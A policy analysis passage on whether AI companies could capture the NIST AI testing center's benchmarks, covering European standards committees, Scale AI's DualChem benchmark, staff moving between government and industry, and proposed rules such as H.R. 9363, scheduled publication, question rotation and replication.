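The study also measured only what commenters sent, not how agencies used it. A company's unsupported claim about its own model may carry more weight than a charity's ten citations, because only the company has the data. Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study, of 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Because agencies often acknowledge a comment without acting on it, anyone looking for capture has to compare the drafts.

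Companies in the NIST consortium can contribute to drafts before the public sees them. Counting the consortium's roughly 280 members by type would show who could take part, but not who wrote the drafts. If 20 companies each assign two engineers to a task group and 40 charities each send someone to an occasional meeting, the charities outnumber the companies on the membership list but probably write very little of the text.

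### Company influence on European AI standards

Researchers know more about who writes AI standards in Europe, where the standards also have more legal force. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard under the European Union's AI Act is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee.

*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who appeared to be on the committee. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

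The group found most of these people on LinkedIn and could not confirm every membership. The European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If the committee had exactly 200 members and everyone on the list was a member, corporations and consultancies could have held between 39% and 68% of the seats. Consultants may be more likely than academics to advertise this kind of work. But the Commission acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants, so the main finding doesn't depend on the LinkedIn data.

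A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realizing that "they all have the same line manager." Few members do the drafting. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

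The best test of this influence was a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to an expert on the European committee, large technology companies pushed hard to use it for the AI Act's quality management rules. The standard deals with how an organization runs itself, whereas the act regulates products. The Commission also objected that the standard addresses risks to the organization rather than the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that concern the act.

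The companies did not get what they wanted. The committee agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where European law required. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected the delay was deliberate. They had no proof, and a sincere disagreement could have taken as long.

The process is also more open in some ways than this account suggests. The trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that once there is a draft, people in member countries can comment on it even if they don't belong to a national standards body. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that transparency is part of the standards organizations' code of conduct, but the same code forbids participants to reveal who else took part, which makes the Commission's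 defence rather weak. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025), the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how the Commission oversees the process, though opening an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing.

NIST's testing standard could face similar pressure, because NIST plans to give its draft to the private committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. Corporate Europe Observatory found listed editors for seven of the international standards the Europeans were drawing on, and six of those editors represented companies.

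### Who supplies the questions

A company that writes part of a benchmark can gain an advantage without leaking any answers. Suppose company A supplies 60 of a test's 200 questions, all about the kinds of work its customers do. Its model, which it trained for that work, solves 90% of those questions and 70% of the rest, for a total of 76%. Without the company's questions, the model would have scored about 70%.

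Developers already write benchmarks for their own use. In November 2026, OpenAI published MedChemBench, a set of 99 medicinal chemistry problems. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that its GPT-6.2 Astra model earned 84.5% of the available credit, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. There is nothing improper about this, and the problems come from published research. But if NIST adopted the benchmark, OpenAI would start with an advantage because it chose the skills to test and has seen the answers.

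The center's main partner for writing questions is Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services. The two signed a research agreement in February 2025, and in autumn 2026 Scale released their first joint benchmark, DualChem. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

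Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the partnership grew out of the company's early contacts with the center. It combined Scale's experience in building tests with the government's knowledge of the risks. When Scale asked which area of national security to start with, the government chose chemistry. Fenkell said the government should also analyze the results and make any policy decisions.

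Scale tested about 30 leading models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so chance can't explain a gap that large. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

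These results are unflattering to developers, which is some evidence that Scale didn't design the test to please them. But the results depend heavily on the experts' ratings. If another panel rated the same questions less dangerous, the models' willingness to answer would look more sensible. The accuracy scores are also ambiguous, since a low score could mean that a model is a poor chemistry assistant or that it would be little help to a poisoner. Scale's researchers wanted to know how much a novice would gain from a model, but a score on written questions can only suggest this, and measuring it directly requires volunteers.

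Fenkell said the DualChem data was held out, but did not say who holds it. Scale must have had the questions in order to test the models. It is unclear whether the government has its own copy, or which of Scale's employees can see the questions. This matters because Scale also sells training data to AI developers. In June 2025, four months after the agreement, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, also publishes rankings of developers' models, based partly on private questions.

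Some of Scale's customers and a large shareholder, Meta, are among the companies whose models it might test. Nobody has shown that Meta or any customer saw DualChem's questions or received a better score. Scale could reduce the risk by keeping the benchmark away from staff who sell or prepare training data, and the center could reduce it further by holding the questions itself. Scale also has a reason to please the government, since Fenkell told FedScoop that it could build similar tests in any field the government cared about.

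Even if no one leaks questions, the agreement could give the government too favorable a picture of the models. When Scale AI announced it in 2025, the company said developers could test their models with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government, and it compared the tests to college readiness exams. Developers could share only their good results, as some applicants do with exam scores. Scale argued that outside testing would save the government from building an expensive testing operation of its own. That is probably true, but with its own operation, the government could decide which results to keep.

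### Employees who change sides

An official who used to work for an AI company may trust its explanations too readily, and one who hopes to work there next may hesitate to criticize it. Several people have worked for both the government and AI companies. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, left OpenAI in 2021 and ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center before joining the institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the institute when it signed the 2024 agreements, joined Anthropic in 2025. Collin Burns's brief appointment as director reportedly ended because of his past at Anthropic. He had given up his equity in the company, according to Tom's Hardware.

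Giving up equity removes the most direct conflict, because the official no longer gains when the company's value rises, but the official may still have friends at the company or hope to return to it. In seven of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts also raised the concern that officials may defer to an industry because of its status. No public evidence shows that Christiano, Kelly or Burns changed a test or a report to help a company.

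A ban on hiring from the leading AI companies would make the center rely more on those companies' current engineers to explain test results, much as NIST relied on the NSA in the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. Few people outside the companies have built or tested the most advanced models. A former employee who can recognize a company's bad excuses can make the center more independent.

### Lobbying over the center's budget

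Congress sets the center's budget each year, and companies can lobby for or against it. A budget of $10 million is small enough for a few members of Congress to change substantially without attracting much attention. The center also had no permanent basis in law as of May 2026, so it had reason to keep influential supporters.

There is little evidence that companies have used the center's budget to put pressure on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly asked for more funding for NIST's AI work, and a better-funded center would depend less on their help. Nobody has reported a company trying to get the budget cut after a bad test result.

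A company could do subtler damage by supporting funding for guidelines while opposing funding for published comparisons, and still truthfully claim to support NIST. Federal lobbying reports would not show whether it had done this, because companies have to list the bills and issues they lobbied on but not the positions they took.

### Which risks get a test

Companies can benefit more from keeping a subject off the list of what the government tests than from changing how the government tests it. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI addiction and the loss of skills among people who rely on AI get too little attention. It links current AI safety priorities to company-led initiatives and technical research. Companies have a commercial motive to keep addiction off the list, since a test of how hard people find it to stop using a chatbot could count against features that keep customers paying.

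The center's main safety tests focus on hacking, biology and chemistry and leave out these harms. Companies may have influenced that choice, but the omissions alone don't show it. The Secretary of Commerce set the priorities, and an official worried about weapons could have chosen the same ones without any company's advice. Tests of dangerous skills can also delay a product or embarrass its developer, so an industry that wants to avoid scrutiny would not obviously choose them.

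To find out, researchers would need to know which subjects people proposed and why officials rejected them. If civil society groups repeatedly asked for a test of addiction, the center's staff supported it, and officials dropped it after companies objected, that would be good evidence of capture. If nobody with the necessary expertise proposed such a test, the problem would instead be a lack of participation.

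### What would show that companies had changed a test?

A benchmark can suit incumbents because their models are better, even if they have not captured it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a regulation matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Evidence of capture would have to link a company's involvement to a change in the test that helps the company for reasons unrelated to the quality of its model.

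If companies supply questions, a tester can score each supplier's questions separately. In the earlier example, company A's model scored 90% on A's 60 questions and 70% on the other 140. If a rival's model scores 70% on both sets, then easier questions don't explain A's higher score on its own set. A's extra 20 points would be slightly more than twice the standard error, assuming the errors are independent. That would be good evidence that A's questions favored its model, though not that A intended this.

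Revisions need a different comparison. Suppose incumbents persuade NIST to remove 30 questions, and their scores rise by 6 points while a newcomer's score falls by one. The removal may have been justified, just as it was right to correct the many faulty problems in FrontierMath. To check, NIST could mix the removed questions with some that it kept and ask experts to look for errors, without telling them which models had missed which questions. If the experts found no more errors in the removed questions than in the others, the change would look much more like capture.

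This comparison would probably miss the most worrying changes to safety tests. Incumbents compete on performance, so each has reason to object if a test favors a rival, but they may all prefer a weak test of dangerous skills. If the test were weakened, their scores would move together, and comparing them would not reveal the change. A better check is to run the old and new versions on the same models and compare both sets of results with those from an outside test, such as one from Britain's AI Security Institute. If the new version missed dangerous skills that both other tests found, the center would need to explain why it made the change.

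No published research has found any of these patterns in the center's tests. This is only weak evidence that the patterns don't exist, because outsiders lack most of the records they would need to find them. The center did not plan to publish the comments on its benchmark guidance, and it has released neither the questions in PortBench nor a full list of its evaluations. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies' control of narrative and regulation threatens the rule of law. Even if that is true of AI policy in general, it would not show that a company had changed a particular benchmark.

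Since 2024, the center has published separate assessments only of Chinese models, whose developers have no access agreements with it. This fits one prediction of capture, that fear of losing access would keep the center from publishing such assessments of companies that grant it access. But the government's instructions to study Chinese models could also explain the pattern.

American open-weight models help separate the two explanations. Meta and Nvidia have released models that the center can download without permission, and neither company is among the five with agreements. If the center were silent mainly because it feared losing access, it should have been more willing to assess these models. It has published no separate assessment of them either, which suggests that the government's focus on China matters more than pressure from the companies.

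## Rules that would make a public benchmark trustworthy

Officials can sideline the NIST center, companies can withdraw their models from its tests, and outsiders can't check most of its results. These problems need different rules. Bills in Congress would give the center a legal basis and more money but would do little to make it publish its results or let others check them.

### A basis in statute

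No law requires the center to exist, so an administration can rename it, change its mission or close it by announcement. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, said in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center should have a basis in law but wanted it to focus on standards.

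On June 18 Obernolte and four colleagues introduced a bill to do this, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A version dated three days before the vote, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would keep the center in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would have to evaluate American models as well as those of foreign adversaries, and publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, which the White House has not done for its secret tests.

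Under this version of the bill, the law would expire after five years, though news reports often describe the bill as making the center permanent. An expiry date gives Congress a reason to revise the center's duties as the technology changes, but it may also lead the center to try to please the people who will decide whether to renew it.

Even with a statute, the center could be neglected, because Congress would still have to fund it each year and the Secretary of Commerce could leave jobs unfilled. The bill would also let the secretary study moving the center out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Department of War would have a different conflict, since it wants to use the models the center would test.

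### A fixed term for the director

The center lost two directors within three months in 2026. A fixed term, such as five years, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, would make it harder to remove a director over an unwelcome report or a former employer. It would also make a mediocre director harder to replace. H.R. 9363 sets no term and doesn't limit the secretary's power to dismiss the director. Even a strong rule wouldn't stop a director from resigning or a secretary from relying on an acting director for months.

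Experience at the US statistical agencies suggests that a fixed term alone is weak protection. By law, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, but the president can end it early. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, about a year and a half into her term, hours after the bureau published a weak jobs report.

The administration also removed the head of the National Center for Education Statistics, which lost 95% of its staff and had to halt most of its data collection. The Independent's *Scores of government statisticians are gone, leaving data at risk, report says* describes these losses, drawing on a report by the American Statistical Association. Three other agencies each lost 25% to 40% of their staff. In some agencies, political appointees with other jobs filled posts that career officials used to hold. Mark Calabria, the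 government's chief statistician, defended political accountability, saying "everything in government is embedded in politics".

Rules about a director's term don't prevent staff cuts, which can weaken an agency as much as a dismissal can. But the agencies' rules still did some good, because the weak jobs figures came out on the date the bureau had announced in advance and stayed published after McEntarfer's dismissal.

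### A duty to publish on schedule

If the center had to publish on set dates, officials would find it harder to hold back a result quietly. The schedule would have to follow model releases, since AI models don't come out monthly like jobs figures. For example, the center could publicly list each evaluation at its start and publish the scores within 30 days of the model's public release. Readers could then see when a report was missing and tell whether the center was releasing only the comparisons that American models won.

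H.R. 9363 lets the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", under a paragraph headed "optional publication". The center would have to test American models but could continue to publish separate assessments of Chinese models only. Its publications would go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, but only as far as the director thought practicable. This review might catch mistakes, but it would not require the center to publish its evaluations.

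The bill also forbids the center to publish information from a company without the company's consent. It is unclear whether this covers a score the center gets by testing a model the company supplied. If it does, any developer could block publication of its bad results. Congress could avoid this by keeping trade secrets and unfixed security flaws confidential while stating that test scores belong to the center.

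A duty to publish would somewhat reduce the center's access to models, because a company that now agrees to confidential tests might refuse public ones. The duty would work better if federal agencies bought only models with a published score. Some details would be too dangerous to release, so in those cases the center could announce that it had tested the model and send the full report to the congressional committees that oversee the center.

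Officials could still influence what the public learns by choosing which models to test. A November 2026 bill offers a partial remedy. It would require a proposed board for investigating major cyber and AI incidents to publish its selection criteria and take a majority vote before opening an investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. If the center published criteria such as "the ten most widely used models", outsiders could see when it skipped one.

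### Money, and the comparison with Britain

More frequent tests and reports would need more staff and computing power. The center received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The Associated Press put the center's budget at about an eighth of that of Britain's AI Security Institute, while Transformer reported that the institute had almost six times the center's funding. The difference probably comes from a $10 million loan to the center from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer adds half of the loan to the $10 million from Congress, which brings the center's funding for the year to about $15 million. A British budget of about $85 million would be 8.5 times the $10 million and 5.7 times the $15 million, so both ratios can be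 roughly right.

The institute also has more than three times as many staff as the center. Its tests have found flaws in leading American models before release, and it has been a useful check on the center's estimates of how far Chinese models lag. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and helps British regulators.

Britain's example is stronger evidence for higher spending than for any particular form of independence. The institute is a government office that ministers ultimately control, and it has no regulatory powers of its own. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. A government that disliked the institute's results could probably weaken it much as the White House has weakened the American center.

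H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center. At the committee's meeting, Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. Transformer reported that a House Appropriations Committee limit had also held the bill to $20 million. In July, Kratsios told the Science Committee that the center could use more money to recruit experts, who can easily earn more in industry.

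Recruiting also depends on how many experts the center can pay well. The bill would let the secretary pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's salary. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 too, but withdrew that amendment as well. Fifteen people might be enough to direct tests of a few models, but the center would struggle to test every major release and write new questions in several fields.

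The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million a year for three years. It would also let the center charge fees to auditors and to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The fees could not exceed the center's costs, and the center could spend them without waiting for Congress.

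Compulsory fees are safer than voluntary payments because a developer can't stop paying after a bad report. They would also make it harder for Congress to punish the center by cutting its budget. But developers would have a new reason to lobby for a smaller center, since every extra test would add to their bills.

### A NIST foundation

Private donations are another possible source of money. In *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that Congress authorize a nonprofit to raise and spend money in support of NIST's work. The foundation could offer fellowships with competitive pay, fund quick evaluations of new models, and run large prize competitions for new benchmarks without the usual federal limits and purchasing procedures.

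Foundations that raise money for government agencies are well established. The CDC Foundation, which supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has raised $2.2 billion since 1995 for about 1,400 programs. A much smaller sum would transform the NIST center.

Such foundations have also drawn complaints about donors' influence. Critics alleged that the National Football League, which was helping to fund a government study of a brain disease linked to repeated head injuries, tried to influence the choice of researchers. The CDC Foundation took money from Coca-Cola for research on obesity and diet. An AI developer that paid for a benchmark would have a similar interest in the result.

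The Federation of American Scientists proposes that donors should have no say in how the foundation manages projects, should declare any interest in the projects they want to fund, and should never give anonymously. These rules would prevent secrecy like that around OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, but they would not stop donors from influencing which subjects the foundation chooses. If a company funded mathematics benchmarks but never tests of AI addiction, the foundation would have more mathematics benchmarks even if the company never asked for anything.

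The foundation could refuse money from companies whose models the center tests. That would exclude the richest likely donors and still not remove every conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt among the biggest donors to AI research, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. A foundation therefore seems better suited to funding fellowships and buildings than to deciding which models to test.

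### Declared conflicts of interest

A public register would list who wrote a benchmark's questions, who paid them and where they worked before. Outsiders could then look for patterns, such as one company's model doing unusually well on questions written by its contractors. Federal law already bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but it doesn't make this information public.

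The center could also bar employees from evaluating a former employer's models for two years. Under this rule, Collin Burns, whom the White House reportedly forced out over his past at Anthropic, could have run the center while a deputy handled Anthropic's models. But the center would lose some of its best knowledge of each company. The rule also wouldn't help with employees who hope to join a company later, because they don't have to disclose that hope.

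Obernolte and Trahan's draft would apply strict rules of this kind to private auditors. The center would license them, and they would have to disclose their funding and show they were independent of the AI industry. An auditor that lost its independence would lose its license. The draft's provisions creating the center contain no similar rules for the center itself, even though it would collect fees from the same industry.

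### Rotating questions with later release

Keeping a test's questions secret protects them from contamination but also hides their errors. The tester can reduce both problems by regularly replacing some questions and publishing the old ones. Suppose a test has 600 questions and the tester replaces the oldest 200 each year. Each question then stays secret for three years, after which anyone can check it.

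Keeping some questions in the test makes it possible to compare one year's models with the next year's. Adding new questions can also reveal whether the older ones have leaked. If a model scores 80% on the 400 older questions and 68% on the 200 new ones, the gap is about three times its standard error. The new questions might be harder, but if other models do equally well on both sets, the first model was probably trained on some of the older ones.

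Three years is a long time to leave a mistake undiscovered, though. FrontierMath's errors lasted about half that long. The center could publish a small random sample of questions as soon as the test begins. If a third of all the questions were faulty, a sample of 20 would contain about seven of them, and outside experts would be likely to notice at least some.

The main cost is writing replacement questions. If an expert question cost $2,000 to write and check, replacing 200 a year would cost $400,000 per subject, or 4% of the center's $10 million appropriation. A test in five subjects would take a fifth of the appropriation. Questions about weapons could never go into the public sample, and only people with security clearances could check them.

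Rotating the questions can't prevent a developer from recording them when its own servers run the test. It also doesn't stop the tester from choosing convenient questions, so a public lottery would still be useful.

### Replication by a second tester

A second tester could catch a wrong setting, a grading mistake or an altered score by running the same test again, and it doesn't need to repeat every test. Suppose the center completes 40 evaluations and five of them contain serious mistakes. If the second tester reruns eight at random, it has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. The center should not know in advance which eight will be rerun, or it could take extra care with those.

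Britain's institute is an obvious candidate because it already works with the center and has the staff. H.R. 9363 would allow the center to share information and collaborate with similar bodies abroad, except in countries it defines as foreign adversaries. But the center would decide what to share, and an American company might not let a foreign government test its unreleased models. A federally funded research center could take the role instead, although it would be less independent of the US government.

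Obernolte and Trahan would let the center order another audit to "reproduce or validate" an auditor's findings, but nobody would have the same power over the center's own findings. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that at least one independent evaluator publish a review of each leading developer's tests and risk reports. Anthropic's support is useful because it would be one of the companies under review, but its proposal also provides no check on the government's work.

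Replication takes more computing power and another agreement with the developer. It also catches only mistakes that the second tester doesn't share, so the second tester should write some of its own questions. The second tester also can't rerun an evaluation it doesn't know about, which makes a public list of evaluations more important.

### A right of reply for developers

Developers sometimes know why a test is unfair. For example, a tester that didn't know about Z.ai's recommended prompt could have published lower mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 in good faith. Before publishing a report, the center could show each developer its settings and results and give it two weeks to respond. The center would correct any mistakes and publish the response with the report.

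The developer should not be able to change the text or delay it further. Otherwise, its right of reply would give it the power to approve the report, as OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5. The center should offer Chinese developers the same right of reply, since it criticizes their models most often in its reports.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft has a useful version of this for urgent warnings from auditors. If an auditor finds that an earlier favorable conclusion no longer holds, the developer must tell the center within seven days what it will do and include the auditor's signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. The center could likewise add a short answer to each developer's reply, so that readers have more than the company's side of a technical dispute.

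Allowing a reply has few drawbacks apart from the two-week delay. Providing evidence for it is harder, because a developer may need to see the questions its model missed to show that the grading was wrong, but seeing them would spoil the test for future models. The center could show them to an outside expert whom both sides accept, which would keep the questions secret but make the process slower.

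### Will Congress pass any of this?

FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June 2026 to get comments before introducing it. The draft was almost 270 pages long and would have blocked some state AI laws, a step most Democrats opposed. They later split it into 11 bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bills sent to the Science Committee cleared it that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

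The rules for private auditors are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep stricter rules, but its text had not appeared by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). H.R. 8516, an older bill from Obernolte and California Democrat Ted Lieu, has a section on the center.

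All these bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

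A bill that only made the center official and gave it more money would probably not need those votes, since Kratsios has supported both. A bill that stopped the Secretary of Commerce from dismissing the director or withholding a report would be much harder to pass, because it would need the approval of the administration and also take power away from it.

### What the public wants

In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, a majority of voters called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted, according to Lau and colleagues. That result doesn't show whom voters want to test AI. The question also combined two subjects, and someone worried about a data center's electricity use may have no opinion about benchmarks.

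The results of a survey about testers would depend heavily on how the questions were worded. If people had to choose between "the government" and "independent experts", NIST's scientists could fit either description, and people's answers about the government might depend on which party was in power. Researchers would learn more by describing NIST, the NSA, a university and a company-funded auditor, saying who funds and controls each one, and asking whose results people would believe.
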